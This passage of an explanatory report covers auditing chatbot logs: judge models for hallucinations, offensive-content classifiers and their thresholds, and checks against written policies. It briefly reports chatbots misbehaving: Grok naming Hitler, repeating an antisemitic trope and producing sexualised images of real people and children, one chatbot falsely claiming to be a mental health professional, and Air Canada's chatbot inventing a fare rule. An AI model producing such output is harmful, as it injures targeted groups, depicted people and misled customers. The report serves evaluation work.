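The new answers are useful only if the model gets the same input as the first time, including the system instructions, the earlier conversation, the retrieved documents and the results of tool calls. If the assistant looks up the kettle order again in May, it may find a refund that staff have recorded since March, and its answers will then differ from the original even if the original was not a guess. The investigator should supply the stored March result instead.

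The provider may also have withdrawn the original model. The shop can then send the old prompts to its successor, but agreement among the new answers shows the successor's certainty, not the original model's. If the new answers disagree with the logged one, that may still be worth checking. For common questions, the old model's replies to other customers can partly replace new samples, if the shop's documents were the same when it gave them.

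### Judge models without documents

A judge model without documents or search results is the easiest detector to apply to an old log because it needs only the text. However, it can draw only on what it learned in training.

The judge is therefore weakest on obscure subjects. Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida (*Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?*, 2025) had models turn true sentences into false ones, for instance by making a Scottish musician Irish, and then asked the same models to find the false sentences. GPT-3.5 Turbo caught 21.9% of them when it had to answer at once and 58.2% when prompted to reason step by step first. Even with reasoning, it caught more than 80% of false statements on geography and companies but less than 40% on people and entertainment. Recall was higher for subjects with more Wikipedia page views. Newer judges have learned more, but a small shop's unpublished rules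 are not in any judge's training data.

AuthenHallu, a dataset labelled by Ren and colleagues, shows how well judges do on real conversations. It contains 400 English dialogues from LMSYS-Chat-1M, each with exactly two exchanges. The researchers dropped unsafe dialogues, grouped the rest by topic and sampled each group in proportion to its size. They left out stories and computer code, which are hard to label as true or false. Hallucination rates reached 60% on mathematics and dates.

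The annotators' agreement of 0.59 (Fleiss's kappa) covers only half of the dialogues, because one person labelled the other half alone.

Ren and colleagues then asked six open models whether each answer contained a hallucination:

| Judge | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-32B | 63.3% | 64.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 53.9% | 72.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 53.9% | 49.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.4% | 49.0% |
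| Llama-3.3-70B | 56.9% | 45.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 62.0% | 27.9% |
| Best majority vote (Gemma-3, Qwen-3, Llama-3.1) | 60.0% | 65.7% |

Qwen-3-32B had the best F1 score, 63.9, compared with 62.7 for the best vote among the judges. Voting corrects errors only if the judges make different ones, and these judges often made the same ones. When the judges saw the first exchange before assessing the second, Qwen-3-32B's precision rose to 68.5% but its recall fell to 60.6%, and most of the other judges did worse.

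Ren and colleagues also compared their three annotators in pairs and found an average F1 score of 73.8. A judge that agreed with the labels as well as the annotators agreed with each other would therefore score about 74. Qwen-3-32B scored ten points lower.

AuthenHallu contains 251 bad answers and 549 good ones, so 31.4% of its answers are bad. To interpret Qwen-3-32B's results for a log with a different share of bad answers, we can use its false positive rate. With 64.5% recall, it flagged 162 of the bad answers. Those made up 63.3% of its flags, so it flagged 256 answers in total, including 94 good ones. Its false positive rate was therefore 94 / 549, or about 17%.

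Now apply the same recall and false positive rate to 10,000 answers of which 5% are bad:

- The judge flags 323 of the 500 bad answers.
- It also flags 1,626 of the 9,500 good ones.
- Precision is 323 / 1,949, or about 17%.

Reviewers would open about six flagged answers for each real hallucination, compared with 20 if they picked answers at random, but they would miss over a third of the hallucinations. If only 1% of answers contained hallucinations, precision would fall to about 4%. This assumes that recall and the false positive rate stay the same, but recall would probably fall, because a better model's errors tend to be harder to spot.

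**Stronger judges.** Like the 2023 answers in AuthenHallu, these judges are dated: all are open models from 2025 or earlier. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, tested a much stronger judge, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol. It received no evidence when it looked for factual errors. In one collection, FAVABench, people had marked the errors in answers that ChatGPT and Llama models had written. In the other, HADTest, GPT-4o had inserted a single error into each bad answer. The table gives the results for statements that contradict known facts, with precision recalculated for a log where 5% of answers are bad:

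| Judge and collection | Recall | False positive rate | Precision at 5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-32B, AuthenHallu | 65% | 17% | 17% |
| GPT-6 Sol, FAVABench | 83% | 48% | 8% |
| GPT-6 Sol, HADTest | 72% | 12% | 24% |

On FAVABench, the stronger judge found more errors but flagged almost half of the 153 sound answers. Some of the flagged answers may contain real errors that the annotators missed, as OpenAI found when it checked cases where its own grader disagreed with people. The sample is also small. Even so, the results give no reason to think a more capable judge makes human review unnecessary.

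Keeping only the judge's high-confidence verdicts would not help much either. Across the five kinds of hallucination in the study, GPT-6 Sol gave a confidence of at least 90% for 88% of its verdicts, and those verdicts included 69% of its mistakes.

Price is less of an obstacle. At the list prices in the study, judging 50,000 answers of similar length would cost about $156 with GPT-6 Sol and about $1 with the cheapest model tested, from Perplexity, which only chooses between fixed verdicts and writes no text. On factual contradictions, the cheaper model had a balanced accuracy of 79%, against 82% for GPT-6 Sol. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of bad answers flagged and the share of good answers passed.

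A judge can detect some hallucinations without outside knowledge because the answer contradicts itself, as in the bat calculation from LMSYS-Chat-1M. Even a strong judge like GPT-6 Sol made many errors on this task, with a balanced accuracy of 78% on documents with inserted contradictions and 65% on step-by-step reasoning.

In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) let judges answer "uncertain" for half a point. On English texts with inserted errors, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 85% and GPT-5.4 scored 71%, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers also wrote encyclopedia-style entries about things that do not exist. Gemini 3.1 Pro marked 93% of the English entries as uncertain, while the smaller GPT-5 Mini marked only 7% as uncertain and nearly all the rest as hallucinated.

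GPT-5 Mini scores better on those entries, but the shop might prefer Gemini's behaviour. The shop's products are real but little known, so a judge that treats every unfamiliar name as an invention would flag most of what the assistant says about them. That fault can't show up in a set of entries whose subjects are all invented.

### Induced and natural hallucinations

Many benchmarks contain hallucinations that researchers produced on purpose. For the widely used HaluEval, they prompted ChatGPT to write "a hallucinated answer that sounds plausible but is factually incorrect". This method is cheap and yields thousands of examples with known labels, but a detector may learn to recognise the traces it leaves in the text rather than hallucinations in general.

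In the usual set-up for HaluEval, the prompt contains both the correct answer and the hallucinated one. Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that a crude comparison of the words in the two answers reached an AUROC of 0.98 without using any information from inside the model. Their own detector, which uses the model's internal activity, scored 0.96 on the same set but only 0.62 when the model wrote its answers freely. The lower figure is the relevant one for logs, because a log does not include the correct answer next to the wrong one.

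Even without such a flaw, an inserted error may not resemble a natural one. Kadotani and colleagues hid the altered word in their false sentences and asked the model to fill the gap. Its choice matched the planted falsehood in only 3.17% of cases, so the model would rarely have made the same error itself. They nevertheless conclude that their sentences reproduce real hallucinations, because the match rate is about four times the rate expected by chance.

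Natural hallucinations can differ in kind from those made by swapping one name or number for another in a true text. *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026) describes a chatbot that falsely told an anxious user, "As a mental health professional, I've worked with many individuals" with similar feelings. A judge model gave the reply a low hallucination score.

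Liu and colleagues found that all six judges did better on HADTest, where the errors were inserted, than on FAVABench, where they occurred naturally. GPT-6 Sol's balanced accuracy on factual contradictions was 80% on HADTest and 67% on FAVABench. On invented facts, it was 93% and 68%. The collections also differ in other ways, such as the models that wrote the answers and the questions they were given, so the origin of the errors may not explain the whole gap.

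Qiu and colleagues report that, across their 14 judges, scores on inserted errors correlated strongly with the ability to detect natural ones. A test with inserted errors can therefore help a company choose between judges, even if the scores are too high. When the researchers trained two models on inserted errors, the models improved on new examples of the same kind but got worse on outside collections of English text and of logs from AI agents.

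*HalluPeer* (2026) describes a detector that was trained only on synthetic errors in peer reviews of scientific papers, then tested on 1,161 real reviews from a 2024 conference. It caught all 20 hallucinations that people had found in those reviews, with a false positive rate of 22.1%. That meant about 252 false alarms, so only 7% of the flagged reviews contained a hallucination. Twenty cases are also too few to establish perfect recall, because a detector that catches 86% of hallucinations would still catch all 20 about one time in 20. A company that wants to know how a detector performs on its own traffic has to label some of that traffic. If 5% of answers contain hallucinations, it needs to label about 400 answers to find 20.

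## Classifying offensive content

Companies can often recognise offensive content in a log from the words of a response alone, without the outside evidence they may need to tell a false claim from a true one. They usually search for it with a classifier, a model trained on thousands of labelled examples to recognise categories such as hate, harassment, sexual content and violence. A classifier's categories are fixed in training, whereas a judge model takes its categories from a written policy that it reads along with each response.

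### From scores to flags

Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026), in *Iris Content Guard*, describe a classifier that the AI company Reflection built for reviewing logged conversations. It scores a response in three steps:

1. It reads the conversation up to the end of the response and produces a long list of numbers, *h*, that summarises what it has read.
2. For each of 14 categories, it multiplies these numbers by weights learned in training, *w*, and adds up the results with a constant, *b*.
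3. It converts each total into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*))

Each category has its own weights, so the scores need not add up to 1 and a response can belong to several categories. Another set of weights scores the user's request. Scoring the request and the response separately matters in a log because a polite refusal of a hateful request is a good response.

Each category has a threshold, and a response that scores above it is flagged. Suppose the kitchenware shop's assistant tells a customer that old people are too stupid to work a kettle. The classifier gives the response 0.83 for harassment, 0.41 for hate, 0.02 for violence and 0.01 for sexual content. If the shop has set every threshold at 0.5, the response is flagged only for harassment. The shop might lower the threshold for sexual content to 0.2, since its assistant has no reason to produce any. A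 service for crime novelists would need a high threshold for violence, or its reviewers would have to read too many ordinary murder scenes.

The next table shows what happens when the shop changes only the harassment threshold. The figures are invented. The log contains 10,000 responses, 50 of which are harassing.

| Threshold | Harassing responses caught | Missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
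| 0.2 | 47 | 3 | 597 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 10 | 149 | 21% |
| 0.8 | 25 | 25 | 20 | 56% |

False alarms also add up across categories. If each of 14 categories wrongly flags 0.5% of good responses, and the mistakes fall on different responses, 7% of good responses will be flagged.

Many developers use a default threshold of 0.5, but *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test in Southeast Asian languages, found that two common classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, had their best F1 scores at thresholds of about 0.1. The makers of a Polish classifier instead raised their threshold for crime-related content. *Bielik Guard* (2026) reports that this lowered recall by 4 to 15 percentage points on a test made up almost entirely of such content. But the new version flagged only 0.63% to 0.73% of harmless prompts from real users, while a rival Polish classifier flagged 4.70%.

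A company can't copy a threshold from one classifier to another, because a score of 0.8 may not mean an 80% chance that the response is bad. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the most accurate classifiers it tested but gave less reliable confidence estimates. Ovalle and colleagues advise teams to choose thresholds using a labelled sample of their own conversations.

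### Recall at a low false positive rate

Early classifiers learned mostly from social media posts. In 2023 Lin, Wang and colleagues, in *ToxicChat*, collected real user queries to a chatbot and found that models trained on the existing datasets did poorly on them. A year later Hu, Piet and colleagues, in *Toxicity Detection for Free*, measured how many of the toxic queries a detector could catch if it was allowed very few false alarms:

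| Detector | Recall at 1% false positives | Recall at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| MULI, their own method | 81% | 43% |
| Llama Guard | 50% | 5% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 39% | 6% |

MULI examines the probabilities that a chatbot gives to the first token of its reply. Words such as "Sorry" become more likely after a toxic prompt, even if the chatbot answers it. Few logs include these probabilities.

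The results depended heavily on the test set. OpenAI's service caught 82% of the toxic prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M at the 1% limit and 64% at the 0.1% limit. Hu and colleagues attribute this to easier prompts, since the service scored 71.5% of the toxic prompts in that collection above 0.5, but only 14.9% of those in ToxicChat.

These tests all used user prompts, but a company reviewing its model's output needs to know how well classifiers work on responses. Ovalle and colleagues tested both, allowing each model to flag at most 5% of safe items. Iris Content Guard caught 93.2% of harmful responses and 78.6% of harmful requests. The next best models were Shieldstral, from Mistral AI, which caught 65.7% of harmful responses, and Qwen3.8-27B, which caught 66.1% of harmful requests.

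GLM-5.3-Flash, a general-purpose reasoning model, would have been the runner-up in a ranking by F1 score on responses, but it caught only 48.3% of the harmful ones under the 5% limit. Reasoning models tend to give scores close to 0 or 1, even when their verdicts are wrong. If dozens of harmless responses share the top score with harmful ones, no threshold can separate them. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that 99.8% of one reasoning model's scores were 0 or 1, and that its recall fell to about a tenth of its original value when false positives were limited to 1%.

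Reflection's figures come from its own English-language benchmark, and results on other traffic are likely to be worse. Even if those figures held, about five in six flags would be false alarms in a log where 1% of responses are harmful.

Independent tests are harder to apply to offensive responses. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems from 17 developers, and the best detected 93% to 96% of harmful content with few false alarms. But the test left out borderline cases. Its model responses are synthetic, and they include no hate speech because models answering hateful statements mostly just agreed, which added little new harm for a classifier to find.

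Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Poly-Guard*, wrote test items from the published rules of social media companies, and the results were much worse. The table gives the range of recall over messaging, community and streaming platforms:

| System | Recall |
|---|---|
| WildGuard | 85–88% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 55–60% |
| OpenAI's newer moderation service | 14–18% |
| Microsoft's Azure Content Safety | 11–13% |

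The commercial services probably did so badly partly because the platforms' rules forbid many things that the services' categories don't cover. The items were also generated statements, questions and conversations, not logged responses.

Benchmarks can give conflicting results about which kind of mistake a classifier tends to make. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), ShieldGemma missed 50.2% of harmful items and Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5%, though both raised fewer false alarms than general-purpose models did on average. In *TRACE* (2026), however, ShieldGemma's false-alarm rate was far higher than its miss rate. Neither result shows how ShieldGemma would perform on a particular company's log.

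On real logs without labels, researchers can report only how much a classifier flags. *ShareChat* (2025) reports that OpenAI's moderation service flagged 3.2% of model responses in the ShareChat collection, 4.12% in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 5.18% in WildChat. A second classifier, Detoxify, gave substantially different rates on the ShareChat conversations. At least one of the two classifiers must be far from the true rate, but researchers can't tell which from the flags alone.

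### Text that misleads a classifier

If a customer pastes in an abusive email and asks for a translation, an accurate translation will repeat the abuse, so a classifier will probably flag it even though the assistant did its job. A villain's speech in a story raises the same problem. Whether these responses count as bad depends on how the company defines its categories, and a company that serves novelists can reasonably define them differently from one that serves schoolchildren.

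People who condemn abuse often repeat its words. *The Surge of Anti-Semitism in German Social Media* (2026), a study of Facebook and Telegram posts, found that language models wrongly flagged posts by people who criticised antisemitic statements and by newspapers that reported on them. Telling the model where a post came from reduced these errors. For a chatbot log, the closest equivalent is to give the classifier the user's request and the system instructions as well as the response.

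Some groups use a slur about themselves in a friendly or defiant way. A classifier trained mostly on insulting uses of the word will still give it a high score for offensiveness, and it can make a similar mistake with expressions that are ordinary in one dialect but rude in standard English. In a related example from *Safety-Flag*, a model flagged a harmless remark that somebody made about themselves. Another model did not flag the sentence "disabled children should not be allowed in public schools", which contains no slur.

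A chatbot belongs to no group, so such language mostly appears in its logs when it copies a user's style. *@GrokSet* (Migliarini, Ercevik et al., 2026) collects public conversations with xAI's chatbot, Grok. One user asked Grok to translate a message of sympathy about deadly rains in Nepal in the voice of the rapper Snoop Dogg, with curse words, and Grok did. The researchers call the result a safety failure, but the user had asked for the swearing and it insulted nobody.

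Classifiers for languages with little training data are trained on fewer local insults and allusions. Collecting more examples helps, but the share of unsafe examples also matters. *TWGuard* (2026) compared two versions of a classifier for Taiwan. The version trained on data with the natural share of unsafe content, 7.2%, raised fewer false alarms than the one trained on a balanced set, and its recall was only slightly lower.

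Other responses are offensive only because of the turn before. "Yes, all of them" is harmless after a question about which kettles are in stock, but not after a question about which immigrants are criminals. A classifier that receives each response separately can't distinguish these cases, so Iris Content Guard also takes the earlier turns as input.

### When annotators disagree

People who see the whole conversation still disagree. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) independently labelled the same 200 conversations for *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, their study of sexualised images made by Grok. They judged whether the user had asked for an intimate image of a real person, and whether Grok had complied. Their agreement (Fleiss's kappa) was 0.73 on the first question and 0.74 on the second. Both are higher than the 0.59 for hallucinations in AuthenHallu, but they probably mean that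 any two of the researchers disagreed on more than one conversation in ten.

Some disagreements arose because an earlier image was missing or nobody could tell whether the person was real, and more evidence would have resolved them. In other cases, more evidence would not have helped, because the annotators saw the same picture and disagreed about whether it was intimate.

Like many researchers, Fontana and colleagues took the majority vote as the correct label. A 2–1 vote then counts the same as a 3–0 vote, and a classifier that gives the outvoted annotator's label is marked wrong. Training labels are no more reliable. Ovalle and colleagues used a panel of language models to label 60,361 training examples as safe or harmful, and the panel matched the majority vote of three human annotators on 83% of responses. Where people would dispute a tenth of the labels, a lead of one or two points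 is weak evidence that one classifier is better than another.

A company still has good reasons to insist on one fixed standard. It has to decide what to do about each response, and two customers who complain about the same words should get the same answer. Calculating recall and precision also requires a yes or no label for every response. If the standard depends on who is reviewing, a rise in the monthly harassment rate may only reflect a change of staff.

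Recording how annotators' votes split preserves information that a majority vote discards. If three of ten annotators find a response insulting, and only those three belong to the group it describes, they may have recognised an allusion that the others missed. A company can also use the split to separate plain abuse from contested cases, which it may want to handle differently. But collecting several votes on every response is expensive and exposes more people to disturbing material. For that reason, Fontana and colleagues gave the 2,643 conversations that their detector had flagged to a single annotator, though they conceded that one person's judgments may not represent other people's.

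A company can do both to some extent by storing every vote on a modest sample and applying one fixed rule to the votes, such as a simple majority, when it reports a rate. If it later decides the rule was wrong, it can recompute the old figures.

### Grok's public log

Outsiders can rarely check how much offensive content a company's chatbot produces. Grok is an exception because it replies to users of the social network X from a public account. *Asking Grok* (2026) collected 452,045 posts from the spring of 2025 by searching each minute of the period separately.

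In July 2025 this openness exposed a serious failure. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI made a change that brought old instructions back into use for 16 hours, according to the company's statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. CBS News reported that when a user asked which 20th-century figure would be best suited "to deal with this problem", Grok took the problem to be "anti-white hate" and named Adolf Hitler. Grok also kept using the phrase "every damn time", which PolitiFact traces to an antisemitic meme about Jewish surnames. Members of Congress wrote to xAI that Grok had repeated a neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour. Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025) describes how X users spotted the pattern and shared examples. Much of the evidence survives only in screenshots because the posts were soon gone.

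Anyone reading the log later could easily have missed all this. Migliarini and colleagues' collection covers March to early October 2025. Detoxify flagged 366 of Grok's replies in it, or 0.09%, and none as a threat or an identity attack. They warn that X may have removed the worst replies before they could collect them. Their July sample was also small, with about 150 conversations for every six hours, or about 400 for the 16 hours of the faulty update. A classifier could also miss "every damn time" because the phrase contains no slur.

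The second episode began in late December 2025, when X users started asking Grok to undress people in photographs or put them in bikinis, and Grok posted the results publicly. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times article by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days. Several groups estimated how many were sexualised. The Times ran two AI models over 525,000 images, one to find women and one to find sexual content, and reporters checked a selection. Red Hot Cyber reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, used GPT-4.1-mini to classify a random sample of 20,000. In *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) used a Gemini model on another 20,000 and checked 100 by hand.

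| Count | Period | What counted | Share of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December–1 January | People in minimal clothing | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | 1–7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| CCDH | 29 December–8 January | People in sexual positions, underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual | 65% |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February–27 March | Intimate images that a user explicitly requested | 3% of conversations with images |

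The Times put the number of sexualised images of women at 1.8 million. CCDH found 12,995 sexualised images of any kind in a random sample of 20,000, or 65%. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that this scaled up to about 3 million of a total of 4.6 million. With a sample of that size, chance alone would move the 65% by less than one point either way. The gap between it and the Times's 41% must therefore come mainly from what each group counted, and perhaps from errors by the models. The Times left out men and aimed for a cautious figure, while CCDH counted anyone in swimwear and, according to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*, did not assess consent.

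CCDH also found 101 sexualised images of children, all checked by hand, and estimated a total of more than 23,000. This estimate is less precise because it is based on so few cases, and the sample is compatible with a total of about 19,000 to 28,000.

Fontana and colleagues found a much lower rate partly because of new restrictions. X limited image generation to paying users in early January and later barred edits that put real people in revealing clothing. By mid-January the share of images showing people in minimal clothing had fallen below 10%, according to AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026). Fontana and colleagues also used a narrower definition and checked every flag. Their detector flagged 2,643 of 50,041 conversations, or 5.3%, and the annotator confirmed 1,526. Without that check, they would have overstated the rate by almost three quarters.

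All these counts cover only what Grok posted on X. AI Forensics found that Grok's own website and app, where outsiders have no log to sample, would produce far more explicit images.

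## Checking responses against a written policy

A judge model can catch a forbidden refund promise only if it receives the shop's rules along with the conversation.

### Whose rules?

Three kinds of rule can apply to the same exchange.

A developer's usage policy restricts what people may do with its models. Somebody who asks for a phishing email breaks the policy even if the model refuses. A sample spam policy in OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) labels requests for spam separately from spam itself, so "Write a sales blast message with 10 links" is labeled as a request.

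OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company wants its models to act, and more detailed safety policies turn its principles into standards that a grader can apply. Some of these standards depend on the user. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra not to take part in romantic role-play with anyone it knows or predicts to be under 18. A judge can't apply that rule unless the log records whether the user was known or predicted to be under 18.

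The deploying business's own rules commonly cover refunds, advice and confidentiality. An insurer might forbid its assistant to recommend a particular insurance policy. One of the rules tested in *BARRED* (2026), a study of custom policy checks, forbids a chatbot to disclose the GPS coordinates of individual employees.

### From a policy to a verdict

Suppose the shop's handbook tells staff that the assistant "should generally be careful about refunds". Two reviewers could disagree about almost any answer under that rule. OpenAI advises against words like "generally" and "usually", and recommends short examples close to the dividing line, both of violations and of acceptable text. The shop could proceed as follows:

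1. Split the policy into numbered rules that each forbid or require one thing.
2. Write down what breaks each rule, what doesn't, and any exceptions. If two rules can conflict, state which one wins.
3. Give the judge the whole conversation, including the system instructions, retrieved documents and results of tool calls.
4. Require a verdict, the number of the rule broken, an exact quotation and a severity from a defined scale. Let the judge pass unclear cases to a person.

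Two of the shop's rules might then look like this:

| Rule | Breaks the rule | Does not break it | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1. Do not promise a refund | "You qualify for a refund" | "Staff will decide about a refund" | The order record shows that staff have approved the refund |
| R2. State only return terms that appear on the returns page | A longer period or a special scheme | A paraphrase with the same meaning | The order record shows that staff agreed other terms |

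Now a customer wants to return an unopened toaster after 45 days. The returns page allows 30 days for unwanted goods. The assistant replies: "Normally you'd have 30 days, but our goodwill period gives you 60, so you qualify for a refund." The shop has no goodwill period. The judge should report two violations:

| Verdict | Rule | Quotation | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | R2 | "our goodwill period gives you 60" | High: the customer may rely on a right that does not exist |
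| Violation | R1 | "you qualify for a refund" | High: the shop may have to pay |

The goodwill period is also a hallucination, like the 24 months in the kettle answer, so a check against the retrieved context would have caught it without using the rules. In other cases, only one of the two labels applies. If the shop did have a goodwill period but left it off the returns page so that staff could offer it at their discretion, the assistant's statement would be true but would still break R2. Getting the toaster's weight wrong would be a hallucination but would break neither rule.

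Software can easily check the judge's quotation by searching the response for the quoted words, and reject the finding if they aren't there. This check is useful because a judge can make things up too. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that the models' reasoning can contain hallucinated content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy they were given to interpret. A reviewer can check a genuine quotation in seconds, though it doesn't prove that the judge understood the rule.

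### Court rulings on chatbot promises

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerned an invented term much like the goodwill period. Jake Moffatt booked a flight in November 2022 after a grandmother's death. Air Canada's chatbot had suggested that customers could apply for the cheaper bereavement fare afterwards, which the airline did not permit. According to Out-Law News, the airline admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading but pointed out that the same message had linked to the correct information.

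The tribunal rejected that defence. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt $650.88 for negligent misrepresentation (Thompson, 2024). PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) quotes the tribunal calling the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions "a remarkable submission." The shop should therefore tell its judge that a false term breaks R2 even when a link to the right page appears beside it.

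*Moffatt* is a small-claims decision and doesn't bind other courts. On 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, a German appeal court, took a similar view in a case against a beauty-treatment company. The company's chatbot had described the two managing directors as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, a title neither held. According to the law firm CMS, the company argued that it was not responsible for what the chatbot told people. The court treated the chatbot's answers as the company's own conduct, as Härting's *A chatbot gone astray* explains, and ordered the company to stop. The judgment was not yet final that June, according to *Liability for AI* (Eckert, 2026).

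The two decisions show that a business can be liable for what its chatbot tells customers. Because neither rested on contract law, they don't show that a business must honour every term its chatbot invents.

### Models that take the policy as input

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that anyone can download in two sizes, 120b and 20b. It reads the policy along with the text and reasons about both before giving a verdict, whereas a trained classifier has to infer the policy from its examples, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). The shop can therefore change its refund rule in the morning and search the log under the new rule that afternoon. Businesses without a policy can start from someone else's. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) introduced a set of teen safety policies written as prompts for the model.

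The approach uses a lot of computing power. OpenAI uses an internal version called Safety Reasoner, and in some recent launches safety reasoning took up to 16% of the total computing power. In areas such as biology and self-harm, small classifiers first pick out the relevant content, and Safety Reasoner checks only that. A log search can reduce computation the same way, but violations that the small classifier misses will never reach the judge.

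**Accuracy.** In OpenAI's own test, each model judged texts under several policies at once, and a text counted as correct only if the model gave the right label under every policy. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard got 46.3% of texts right and the smaller one 43.6%, compared with 43.2% for the much larger GPT-5 Thinking and 52.2% for Safety Reasoner. This strict scoring lowers the results. For example, a judge that is right 93% of the time on each of ten policies will get all ten right only 48% of the time, if its mistakes are independent. OpenAI doesn't state how many policies it used, so the accuracy on a single policy is unknown.

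OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still beat gpt-oss-safeguard. The advantage of reading the policy should appear when the rules are new. Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *AdaGuard*, tested this at the bank Capital One with policies that their own model had not met in training:

| Model | Reads the policy | F1 score on new policies | Average seconds per item, all tests |
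|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | No | 73.7 | 0.8 |
| WildGuard | No | 77.5 | 1.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, low effort | Yes | 86.7 | 8.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, high effort | Yes | 77.7 | 63.0 |
| AdaGuard | Yes | 88.2 | 7.5 |
| Gemma 4 26B, a general-purpose model | Yes | 88.8 | 3.9 |

The fixed-category classifiers did better here than they would on the shop's rules, because the test policies came from public safety datasets. A general idea of harmful content helps a lot in applying those policies, but not in deciding whether somebody has promised a refund. The test also used user messages rather than responses. Still, it gives a company reason to try an ordinary model such as Gemma before installing a specialised judge.

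AdaGuard is one of several 2026 successors designed to reduce the computation needed for reasoning. It predicts how difficult each policy is to apply to the text and writes out its reasoning only for the difficult ones. *LPG* (2026) instead keeps the reasoning in a compressed internal form, and reports that guards that write it out run more than ten times slower. For a log search, the written explanation may be more useful than the time saved.

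**Long policies.** Real policies have dozens of rules, and some rules change the effect of others. In Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, researchers at ByteDance and the University of Melbourne paired 1,000 synthetic conversations with three policies each. The simplest has about 16 independent rules. The next adds exceptions and conditions, for about 29 in all, and the hardest expresses its 33 or so rules in invented concepts that no model has seen before. A model had to name exactly the rules that the conversation broke, usually five to seven of them:

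| Model and method | Independent rules | With exceptions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

Checking one rule at a time raised gpt-oss-safeguard's score on policies with exceptions from 2.0% to 42.3%. The researchers had already gathered the relevant exceptions and conditions for each rule, which accounts for part of the improvement. Checking each answer against 29 rules separately would also require 1.45 million judgments a day for a service that gives 50,000 answers a day.

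A company that only wants to know whether an answer broke any rule has an easier task than the one tested here. Some of the mismatches may also be errors in the labels, which other language models supplied and people spot-checked. The scores are still a good reason to keep policies short. In early tests, OpenAI found that gpt-oss-safeguard worked best with policies of 400 to 600 tokens, though it could give reasonable results at about 10,000.

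### OpenAI's production benchmarks

OpenAI uses judge models and written policies to test its models before release. Its production benchmarks are sets of difficult conversations that resemble real traffic, sorted by category. The model under test answers, and a grading model checks whether the answer contains anything the relevant OpenAI policy disallows. The score, called *not_unsafe*, is the share of answers that pass. An unhelpful answer can pass because the grading model checks only for disallowed output.

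OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports results on a benchmark OpenAI created for conversations in which users showed signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. The August 2025 version of ChatGPT's default model scored only 0.273, while an updated version released on 3 October scored 0.926.

OpenAI builds these benchmarks around cases that its existing models handle badly, and therefore warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. It also runs the tests without the safeguards that protect users of the finished product. So the 0.273 does not mean that ChatGPT mishandled 73% of such conversations in August.

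OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives both kinds of rate. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 5.2% of the benchmark conversations on sexual content. To forecast the rate in ordinary ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI had the model write new final answers to past exchanges. The forecast was 0.07% of turns, about 75 times lower than the benchmark rate. For harassment, OpenAI forecast 8.6 violations per 100,000 turns.

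Scores from different OpenAI system cards are not directly comparable, because the company changes its policies, graders and test sets. In the July 2026 card, OpenAI merged the hate and harassment benchmarks. By September, it was calling the main measure the "safe completion rate" and applying it to the model's actions as well as its words.

### Where policy checks go wrong

Judges often react to a keyword and miss its meaning. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 sometimes treated a statement the chatbot had denied or attributed to someone else as the chatbot's own view. A judge that makes this mistake might flag "I can't promise you a refund" under R1. Judges also applied exceptions too readily when one phrase resembled the condition, overlooking the rest of the context. Adding such cases to the policy as examples should help, but each one makes the policy longer.

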